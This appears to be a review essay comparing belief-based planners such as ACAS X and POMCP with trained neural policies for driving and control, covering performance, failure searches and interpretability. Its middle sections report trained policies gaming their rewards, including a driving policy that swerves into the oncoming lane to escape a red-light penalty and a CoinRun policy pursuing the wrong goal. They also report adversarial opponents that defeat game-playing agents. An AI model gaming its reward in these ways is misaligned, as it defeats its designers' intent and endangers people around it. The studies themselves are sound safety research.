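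With four pedestrians crossing from both sides, the network crashed in 15.2 per cent of runs, the planner in 6.6 per cent and the hybrid in 6.3 per cent. The network and the hybrid had trained for this test with only two pedestrians, both crossing from the right. The hybrid's planner evidently made up for much of what its network had not learned.

Later driving studies also favour hybrids. In *HyPlan*, Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025) tested a successor to HyLEAP on about 23,000 pedestrian scenes in another simulator. Their baselines included two deep reinforcement learners and a POMDP planner. They report that HyLEAP's successor may drive more safely than the baselines and that it plans much faster than the other planners. They too assumed that the car measures the positions of visible pedestrians without error.

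*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) covers driving at intersections with other vehicles. Its planner repeatedly optimises a short trajectory using a model of the car, but does not maintain a belief state. The planner completed the crossing 9.1 per cent more often than a network trained by reinforcement learning, but the difference in collisions could have been due to chance. A hybrid, in which a network suggested target speeds to the planner, completed more crossings and had 21.2 per cent fewer collisions than the planner alone.

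### Giving the network the planner's model

In most of these comparisons, the planner had more information about the task than the network did. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave both the same complete model. They trained a recurrent network in a fast simulator built from the model, while existing planners used the model directly. On problems with large state spaces, the learning method outperformed the best existing planners. These planners have to explore a vast number of beliefs or possible controllers, whereas the network can treat similar histories alike.

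The method, called Lexpop, also gives a guarantee about the result. It samples the network's behaviour and builds a finite-state controller that imitates it. The controller has a limited number of memory states, with fixed probabilities for choosing an action and moving to the next memory state after each observation. Combining the controller with the model leaves no choices to make, so a standard verification program can calculate the expected reward. The guarantee applies to the controller, not the network, and does not show how far the controller is from optimal. The problems had a finite set of observations, with no camera images.

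Lexpop's success means that the claim of "better policies" is not true in general. Planners did best on small tasks with an accurate model, and when engineers could write a change in the task into that model. Their advantage was small or absent when learned policies had good labels, worked in familiar conditions, or trained on the same large model. The experiments do not show how much planning itself contributes when the inputs include images. To measure that, researchers would have to give a planner and a modern recurrent network the same pretrained perception model, belief and simulator, and test both on images much larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

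## Searches for failures in both kinds of controller

The experiments that compared planners and networks measured performance in conditions the researchers had chosen. Predictability also depends on how a controller behaves in conditions nobody thought to test, so researchers search for situations in which it fails. They have done this for trained networks, planners and programs that combine the two.

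Trained policies can surprise their designers in three ways. Two runs of the same training program may produce policies that behave differently. A policy that works well may fail when its inputs or surroundings change. A policy may also pursue the wrong goal, either because the designers specified the wrong reward or because the network learned something that coincided with the right goal only during training. The classic studies of these problems date from 2017 to 2022, when training runs were much smaller, so they are better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they happen now.

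### Ten training runs that differ only by chance

Training begins with random weights and involves trying many actions at random, and a number called the seed determines these random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms.

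An experimenter who trains two algorithms only five times each cannot tell whether luck produced a difference between them. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those divisions will always look extreme. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Average rewards on HalfCheetah also depended on the code, with three public implementations of the same algorithm and network layout averaging 1,939, 834 and 205. Results were much steadier on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for that algorithm's average reward was 2,854 to 3,076.

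Engineers can test the particular network they deploy as much as they like. Variation between random seeds mainly makes the result of the next training run hard to predict, so a team that retrains a network to fix a fault has to test the new one from the beginning.

### An opponent that wins by lying down

By 2017 several teams had shown that small changes to an image's pixels can make a trained policy act badly. Other road users, however, can change what a car's camera sees only by moving around in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent's movements alone could defeat a trained policy.

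Gleave and colleagues used simulated robots that had learned by self-play, training against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finishing line. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the runner's own training. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights. It won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

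To check the cause, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the new blocker, although it did worse against a normal one. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the runner's losses. The new blocker had learned particular postures that disrupted the runner's network.

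The attack worked better in a wrestling game between humanoid robots, where 24 numbers describe the opponent's joints, than in the same game between four-legged robots, where 15 do. If vulnerability keeps rising with the number of inputs, policies that see thousands of pixels would be even more vulnerable, but two kinds of robot are weak evidence for such a trend.

### Tree search did not remove the weakness

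KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, offers a partial test of whether planning protects against such attacks. It combines a neural network, trained by self-play, with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, while the search looks ahead using the rules of the game. KataGo has access to the whole board and the exact rules, so its mistakes can't be due to a hidden state or a wrong model of the game.

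Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts have learned to use this method without a computer's help.

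More search helped, but not nearly enough. The network probably overestimates how safe the ring is, so the search doesn't detect the danger until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Hybrid driving systems such as HyLEAP, in which a network estimates the values in a planner's search tree, could have the same weakness. The result is weaker evidence about planners such as HSVI, which calculate their values from the model and bound the error. Driving also differs from Go, where the opponent gains from every mistake, because most drivers and pedestrians are trying to avoid a collision too.

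### A coin at the end of the level

The third kind of surprise is the hardest to notice, because the controller looks competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The policy took the screen image as input, and its only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the policy still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

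*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, measured how little the coin influenced a policy trained in this way. The policy collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 56 per cent for a character that moved right while jumping and ducking at random.

Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to find out whether the policy had learned to run to the right or to the wall where the coin usually stood. When they made the wall permeable, the character went through it and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the network that estimated future rewards during training gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the real goal of reaching the coin.

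More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them wherever they were placed. However, designers can add variety only if they realise that it is missing. For example, a car trained in a city where every ambulance was white might learn to give way to white vans.

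A planner with an explicit reward cannot develop this fault in the same way, because it calculates its actions from that reward. However, its perception model can. For example, if an image classifier's training images only showed coins next to walls, it might report a coin wherever there was a wall, and the planner would then head for the wrong place.

### What larger training runs changed

Driving research has since moved to a much larger scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-processor machine. The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it outperformed earlier methods on three benchmarks. They report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents,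 or more than 3 million kilometres. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

These figures measure different things. In Gigaflow's long test, the same policy also controlled the other cars, unlike in real traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward may behave unpredictably around people and fail to coordinate with them safely.

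Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by changing the surrounding traffic. They ran a self-play policy, a planner called PDM and a hybrid of the two through 1,000 difficult scenes from recorded traffic. PDM, which keeps no belief, generates 15 possible trajectories, predicts that every other vehicle will keep its present velocity for four seconds, and picks the highest-scoring trajectory. The hybrid uses the self-play policy only when all 15 trajectories fail. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or does not reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for driving quality.

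| Controller | Traffic run by the self-play policy | Rule-based traffic | Traffic imitating people | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Hybrid | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The table only partly supports Distelzweig and colleagues' conclusion that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. In recorded traffic, the policy's score fell by 35 per cent, but PDM's also fell by 29 per cent, even though PDM had no training opponents. Recorded traffic is harder for any controller because the vehicles do not react to the car. The clearest sign of overfitting is in the traffic that imitates people, where the policy's score fell by 19 per cent and PDM's rose slightly. The policy still beat PDM in every column. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, most of them easier, PDM beat the policy, and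 the hybrid beat both.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu and traced its failures. Their better policy scored 29 out of 100 on a standard set of test routes, against 93 for Gigaflow. They examined 110 cases in which it broke the rules at a red light. In about 84 per cent, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line, which the benchmark penalises but their training did not. In the other 16 per cent, the policy swerved into the oncoming lane and drove round the stop line. The simulator penalised cars for crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so driving round it escaped the penalty.

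Other rules had almost no effect. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the result changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid collisions by negotiating, without learning who has priority. A human driver who expected it to follow the rules could be badly surprised.

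Gigaflow hardly ever ran a red light, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward for traffic lights was very similar to theirs. Their network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and they trained it on a different map with far less experience. Any of these differences might explain why the two controllers behaved differently at red lights, and nobody could have predicted the result from the reward alone.

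Early policies made no real progress in CARLA, a simulator with more realistic steering, because they turned too much or too little. Robust training solved this problem. The researchers varied each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent during training, without giving the policy the amounts, and the policies learned to handle the variation.

Scale has thus made learned driving far more reliable in familiar simulated traffic, but changes in traffic and gaps in the reward still cause failures. These policies also all take lists of road users and road markings as input, not camera images, and the lists used by Sisask and colleagues contain no errors.

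### Making a planner's failures likely

Researchers have also gone looking for failures in planners, most thoroughly in ACAS X. Random simulation is a slow way to do this, since a mature system rarely fails. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner controls the disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and collects a reward for making the system fail in a plausible way:

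$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a bonus, $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The learner uses the distance to detect when it is getting closer to a collision. The logarithms favour likely events, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one collision needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs one with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.5 each. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first and −6.0 for the second, so the learner gets a higher reward for the second, which is two and a half times as likely.

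The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so Lee and colleagues could not read its internal state. They instead let the learner choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so a tree search much like POMCP's can return to a promising point and try different seeds from there.

The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic. Both aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS X. The pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 encounters, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. In a separate set of 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near mid-air collisions.

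The two-aircraft failures fell into a few types, and most had more than one cause:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so that a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft.
- One aircraft turned unusually fast, which left much less time before the closest approach.
- A pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the advisory before obeying it.
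- Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other.

With three aircraft, the search also found a flaw in coordination. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages that determine which one climbs and which one descends. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

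### Comparing the planner with its predecessor

Designers learn little from a failure that no system could have prevented. Lee and colleagues therefore ran two simulations in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with the older TCAS, and rewarded the learner for making one system fail while the other kept the aircraft apart. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best results from each. Of these 27,000 results, 28 were near-collisions under ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and they came from ten starting positions. When the researchers reversed the roles, they found 39 near-collisions under TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting positions.

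Several of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft climbing or descending very fast, sometimes while turning. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when the aircraft are closing quickly. In two of the examples, TCAS prevented the near-collision by alerting earlier. TCAS also had trouble with reversals. In one encounter, the pilots' delayed responses were out of sync with its advice, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before they met.

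These tests provide little evidence about how ACAS X handles uncertainty. They included no sensor noise, so the system had less uncertainty to represent in its belief than it would in flight, although it still had to estimate some quantities, such as the other aircraft's vertical speed.

### How planners surprise their designers

Many of these failures happen because the world differs from the planner's model. In the model behind the ACAS X table, the intruder's vertical acceleration is random and centred on zero, so a sustained dive towards the other aircraft is very improbable. PDM assumes that nobody will change speed, so its predictions never include another driver slowing down to let it in. It also cannot change lanes, and Distelzweig and colleagues describe it as too cautious as a result.

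A badly set reward can do as much damage. In the toy version of ACAS X, the planner advised a descent one second before a possible collision because staying silent had a value of −25. If a designer who wanted fewer alerts raised the penalty for an alert from 1 to 30, the planner would correctly maximise its reward by staying silent, despite a one-in-four chance of a collision. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, a planner given the same reward would also drive round the stop line if its search found that route, so loopholes of this kind are not limited to neural networks.

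Online planners sample, so their decisions can vary by chance, while a fixed table's cannot. In the intersection example, after the siren detector has fired, the probability of an ambulance is 0.19 and the car should wait. If its planner represents the belief with 25 particles drawn at random, the car will cross when no more than two of them contain an ambulance, which happens about 12 per cent of the time. With the same software and readings, the car would therefore usually wait but sometimes drive into the ambulance's path. With 500 particles, the chance of this mistake is far below one in a million. Engineers can record the random seed and replay the decision, but passing a test once does not show that the car will pass it again.

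So planners can also produce versions of all three surprises. Their equivalent of seed variation can recur at every decision, whereas a trained network with fixed weights can give the same output each time it receives the same input.

### Finding the cause and repairing it

In principle, an engineer can trace a planner's failure to a number in the model, the reward or the belief. The ACAS X searches did not trace failures this way, because the searchers could not see inside the program. Lee and colleagues grouped the failures by hand and inferred the causes from the flight paths, much as Sisask and colleagues did from recordings of their network's driving. For the triple crossing, Lee and colleagues could only suggest that TCAS's cruder tracking of the other aircraft's altitude played a part. Unlike Sisask and colleagues, the ACAS X developers could check such a suggestion against the program's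 contents.

The fault is also easier to correct in a planner, but the correction can have side effects. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary traffic. Changing a penalty also means recalculating the table, which may alter the advice in states unrelated to the original failure. Lee and colleagues recommend the parallel search for this situation, since it lets engineers run the new version against the old one and look directly for failures that the repair has introduced.

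Repairs to trained policies have worked less well. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker that lay down, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But the retrained runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kinds did better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. The researchers then trained new blockers against the repaired runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner up.

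KataGo's history is similar. Wang and colleagues' first attack made the program pass its turn too early, which ended the game. A hand-written rule that forbade such passes stopped the attack completely and barely affected KataGo's strength. They then found the ring attack, and nobody has found a comparably simple rule against it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. KataGo then never lost to the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker beat the strongest version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. In the second, Tseng and colleagues put another version through nine rounds of attack and retraining. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that version, beat it in 81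 per cent of games when that version examined fewer positions per move. The third repair, a different type of neural network, did not help either. The successful attacks were mostly variations on the ring, which human players find easy to counter once they understand it.

Failures that occur without a hostile opponent look easier to fix. More varied levels fixed the coin problem, and varied steering made the Tartu policies usable in CARLA. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, which should close the loophole, but they have not yet trained a policy with it. They cannot write a reward for the rule about giving way because they have no general way to tell whether a car has yielded. They suggest adding examples of human driving, an approach tried in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). A planner's designers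 would face the same difficulty if they had to express that rule as a reward.

### What a failure search cannot show

A system may still be unsafe if a search finds no failures. Lee and colleagues write that in the 82 encounters where the search found no near-collision, either none was possible or the search missed it. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method can settle on a failure that is only locally the most likely, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. The search cannot find failures that depend on a manoeuvre the simulator cannot produce.

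The number of failures found also doesn't measure how often a system fails. The search produced near-collisions in 18 per cent of its encounters because it was designed to find them. In ordinary simulations of nearly six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later prototype of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000, about a thousand times lower. The rate for TCAS was 2.2 in 10,000. These rates are for simulated encounters with simulated pilots, and the real rate also depends on how often aircraft get into such encounters.

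Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit is known only if the search has found the most likely failure, and it applies to each sequence of events separately. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion and a million others are just as likely, the total risk is about one in a thousand.

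These results also don't show which kind of controller fails more often. The attacks on networks used opponents that could do anything the game allowed, while the ACAS X search favoured manoeuvres that real pilots might make. Adaptive stress testing could test both kinds of controller in the same way, because it needs no access to their internals. Koren and colleagues describe applying it to a neural network that balances a pole on a cart and to a rule-based car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the crossing test, the search controls both the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. Running that search on a belief-based planner and an end-to-end network for the same crossing would compare them directly, but none of these studies did so.

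## Studies of what people can learn from a planner and from a network

Engineers who find a failure still have to work out why the controller acted as it did. In a belief-based planner, they can inspect quantities that a designer named, such as the probability that an ambulance is present, whereas a trained network's weights and activations have no such names. This does not necessarily make planners easier for people to understand, and the few studies of the question have used small tasks.

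### The parts of a planner that engineers can inspect

An investigator may want to know why the car at the intersection waited after an alarm. The planner's records contain the belief, the model, the rewards, the action values and, if the planner looked more than one decision ahead, the search tree. If the car has only one decision to make, the records explain it fully without a tree. At a belief of 0.19, crossing is worth about −11 and waiting −1. If the car has two decisions to make and waits even before any alarm, the action values show that waiting is worth more than crossing at once, but the investigator has to follow the tree's branches to find out why.

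That tree has two branches, but a DESPOT tree for 500 scenarios can have 30 million nodes, and the ACAS X table has nearly 650 billion grid points. An investigator can look up any entry but cannot read them all, so one who correctly explains one decision still knows little about the next. POMCP does not even store a complete policy, because it computes each action only when it is needed. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) states that this makes POMCP's policies hard to interpret and their errors very hard to detect.

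### Fitting rules to POMCP's decisions

Mazzi and colleagues developed XPOMCP, a method that summarises POMCP's behaviour as a short logical rule. An expert writes the rule with the numbers left blank, for example "drive fast if the probability of a clear path is at least $x$". A solver then finds the numbers that make the rule agree with as many decisions as possible in a record of beliefs and actions. Decisions that still break the rule may be errors.

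The researchers first tried this on Tiger, a standard problem with a treasure behind one door and a tiger behind another. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure's door, −100 for opening the tiger's and −1 for listening, which indicates the wrong door 15 per cent of the time. To create errors, they gave POMCP a wrong value for the range of possible rewards, which it uses to decide how much to explore. With the range set to 40 instead of 110, about 24 per cent of its decisions were wrong.

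The rule fitted to one such set of runs was still sensible. Under this rule, the agent listens while the probability of the treasure being behind either door is at most 0.847, and opens a door once the probability for that door reaches 0.966. The gap between these numbers exists because hearing the tiger once gives a belief of 0.85, hearing it again on the same side gives 0.97, and no belief in between occurs. The rule therefore amounts to opening a door after hearing the tiger behind the other door two more times than behind this one.

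XPOMCP correctly classified 98.7 per cent of the decisions in these runs as right or wrong, compared with 58.5 per cent for isolation forest, a general method for finding unusual data. The comparison gave XPOMCP an advantage, because the expert's template already had the form of the best policy, and because isolation forest is designed to detect rare events and these errors were not rare.

The second test was closer to a real application. A robot drives along a path of eight segments without knowing whether each is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and it chooses among three speeds. According to the fitted rule, it drives fast if any of these conditions holds:

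- The probability of a clear segment is at least 0.910.
- The probability of heavy obstruction is at most 0.013.
- The probabilities of a clear and a lightly obstructed segment are at least 0.838 and 0.132.

Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke this rule. A short rule can only approximate a complicated policy, so XPOMCP also measures how badly each decision breaks it. It compares the belief $P$ at that moment with many beliefs $Q$ that satisfy the rule, and takes the smallest Hellinger distance:

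$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\big)^2}$$

This distance runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no state in common. Only four decisions were more than 0.1 away. The worst was at a distance of 0.35, where the robot drove fast with almost no information about which of the three conditions held (its probabilities were 0.335, 0.331 and 0.334).

Anyone who looked at the belief for that step would have seen the problem, but without the rule they would have had to find that step among 3,500. The researchers could not compute the exact policy for this task, so they checked the flagged decisions by hand, and nobody knows how many errors the method missed. A flagged decision can also be correct for a reason that the rule leaves out, such as the state of later segments.

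In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), the same researchers applied fitted rules as the planner ran, replacing any action that broke one. The corrected planner outperformed ordinary POMCP when the setting was wrong, and it still did well when some of the decisions used to fit the rules were wrong.

A later method from Verona learns the form of the rule as well as its numbers. *Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot collecting valuable rocks on a grid. The user supplies only concepts, such as the distance to a rock and the probability that it is valuable, and fewer than 800 recorded runs were enough to learn readable rules. The group has also used the method to explain driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, without looking inside them. Rule extraction therefore works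 for networks too, provided that someone can describe their inputs in meaningful terms, which is easy for a belief but hard for a camera image.

### Explanations for a robot's human partner

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested whether information from a planner helps people make decisions. They recruited 220 people online and analysed data from 202. Each participant searched buildings with a simulated scout robot, which used a POMDP to assess whether a building was safe. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting it on took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and restarted the mission.

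Some participants had a robot that was always right, and others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. The robot either gave only its verdict or added an explanation, which software produced by inserting values from the POMDP into prepared sentences. The explanation gave readings from two sensors, readings from three, or the robot's confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The table shows the averages for the faulty robot.

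| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Correct decisions (%) | 71.9 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| Successful missions (%) | 52.2 | 43.0 | 93.7 | 97.0 |

The three-sensor and confidence explanations significantly improved every measure compared with no explanation. The two-sensor explanation did not, apparently because it gave people no way to act on their doubts. They might distrust the camera, but only the third sensor, a microphone, could pick up a suspicious conversation that revealed what the camera had missed. When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference.

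A companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), reports that the faulty robot was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. Someone who always followed its advice would therefore have been right in about 83 per cent of cases. People without an explanation did worse than that, while people who saw the confidence figure did better, so they must have overruled the robot at some of the right moments. (The companion paper is not a replication. It covers 140 people, and its averages match those of the first paper so closely that the participants evidently overlap.)

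The evidence about understanding is weaker because participants rated their own understanding and were not tested on it. Those who saw only a confidence figure rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making about as highly as those who saw three sensor readings, although they could not have learned from the figure that the camera was broken. Participants also reported understanding the reliable robot better than the faulty one (5.98 versus 4.70), which suggests that the ratings partly reflected how well the missions went. All 18 people with incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. If people who found the explanations confusing were more likely to drop out, the results overstate how well explanations work.

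Neither of the helpful explanations required a planner. Any controller can display its sensor readings, and a network can display a confidence figure if its designers have checked that the figure is accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a larger study, in which 286 people used explanations such as decision trees, probability scores and similar past cases. It notes that researchers have no standard way to measure whether an explanation works, so results are hard to compare across studies.

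### What researchers can recover from a network

The most familiar tool for interpreting image-based networks is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. If a driving network brakes, the map might highlight a pedestrian, but it does not show whether the output depended on the pedestrian's direction, speed or bright coat. Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of information rather weak because it mostly shows which part of the image the network attends to.

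The map may also be misleading. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) warn that explanations of single predictions may not match what the network computes, citing Atrey and colleagues (2020). Atrey and colleagues tested explanations based on saliency maps by changing the state of Atari games and observing how the policy responded. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them. Sisask and colleagues likewise measured the influence of stop lines directly, by hiding the lines from their driving policy.

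Researchers can also look for a belief in the memory of a recurrent network. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the probability of an ambulance, from the network's hidden state. The corridor experiment of Lambrechts and colleagues suggests that the hidden state often contains information about the belief, but training a probe, like their check, usually requires the true model. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the policy uses it, researchers would have to alter that part of the hidden state and see whether the action changes.

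Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, designed a policy whose memory is easier to read because it is always in one of a few numbered states (ten for Tiger). After training, they ran the policy 10,000 times and graphed how it moved between combinations of memory state and observation. In the graph, the policy opens a door after hearing the tiger behind the other door at least twice in a row.

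Nishimori and colleagues use a version of Tiger with the same odds as the one in the POMCP study and every reward divided by 100, so the two policies can be compared. The policies nearly match, but they differ when the tiger's growl comes from the left, then the right, then the right again. The correct probability that the tiger is on the right is then only 0.85, and opening the left door has an expected reward of −6.5 on the original scale. Under the rule fitted to POMCP, the agent listens again, while the network, if its graph is taken literally, opens the door. On a problem this small, people can read a network well enough to find a flaw in its policy. Nishimori and colleagues write that their method is limited to relatively simple tasks, and that large or continuous memories are much harder to explain.

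Chen and colleagues added a readable output to a network that drives in the CARLA simulator. The network compresses a history of camera and laser images into a list of numbers called the latent state. One part of the system uses the latent state to choose an action, and another uses it to draw the readable output, an overhead map of the surroundings. The system drove better than several standard reinforcement learning methods, so adding the map evidently did not ruin performance, but this comparison does not isolate the map's effect.

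If the map omits a cyclist, engineers have good reason to suspect that the latent state does too. A correct map is less informative, because the policy acts on the latent state and may rely on something the map does not show. By contrast, a planner that receives a list of road users cannot act on anything outside that list.

### Policies in the form of decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input to choose an action, so a person can trace any decision. Researchers usually train a network first and then train a tree to imitate it, as in the VIPER method of Bastani and colleagues (2018). Kohler and colleagues point out that the tree that best imitates a network may not earn the most reward, so they studied training the tree directly with reinforcement learning.

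The main test was a four-cell world in which a decision tree needs only one question, whether the agent is in the left-hand column. If it is, it should go right, and otherwise it should go down. This tree performs as well as any policy, so using a readable policy does not reduce performance here once someone has found the tree.

The method hides the agent's position so that the learner has to build a tree. The learner can either move or test a condition such as $x \le 1$, and each move erases all the test results. The tests before a move form a path through the tree, and a separate reward for testing controls the tree's size. Hiding the position turns an easy, fully observed problem into a POMDP in which the policy has no memory of earlier moves.

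Q-learning found the best tree in only 3 per cent of runs. It found the best policy in 50 per cent of runs when it could see the position and did not have to produce a tree. It often learned a tree with no questions, which always moves in the same direction. Variants that used the hidden position during training did better but remained unreliable. In a control task where the agent's actions did not affect the next state, the same algorithms consistently found the best tree even with the position hidden. Kohler and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to partial observability, and they recommend imitation or trees whose structure is fixed in advance.

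These figures measure how hard it is to find a small tree, not how much performance a small tree would lose on a difficult task. A larger tree can reduce that loss, but a tree with a million branches is no easier to read than a planner's table. The tree's questions must also use quantities that mean something to an engineer, such as the distance to an obstacle rather than the brightness of a single pixel. A readable tree for a camera-based controller would therefore need a perception model to extract those quantities from the images.

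### Are explicit models really easier to understand?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that explicit models only look easier to interpret. Its example is a small model in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The variable names make the model seem clear, but the calculations don't use them. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. If someone replaced the names with random strings, the model would work as before, but readers would no longer know what it was about.

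On this view, interpreting a model means finding out what its variables correspond to in the world, so a variable called "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron that seems to respond to trees. The post adds that people can at least tell when they don't understand a network, whereas a familiar variable name can make them think they understand something they don't.

A named variable can still be inaccurate, as ACAS X's variable for horizontal timing was in the counterexample of Jeannin and colleagues. They could identify the error because the variable had a stated meaning, which they could compare with the actual geometry. With an unnamed neuron, they would first have had to work out what it was supposed to represent.

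This advantage shrinks when parts of the planner are learned. An image classifier's "green" is a name attached to a network's output, and the numerical codes that represent images in Hoerger and colleagues' planner have no names.

The other disagreement is about size. One commenter on the post accepts its main argument but calls the title too strong. The commenter argues that an explicit model that needs five parameters for a task is obviously easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable. The commenter suggests the weaker claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

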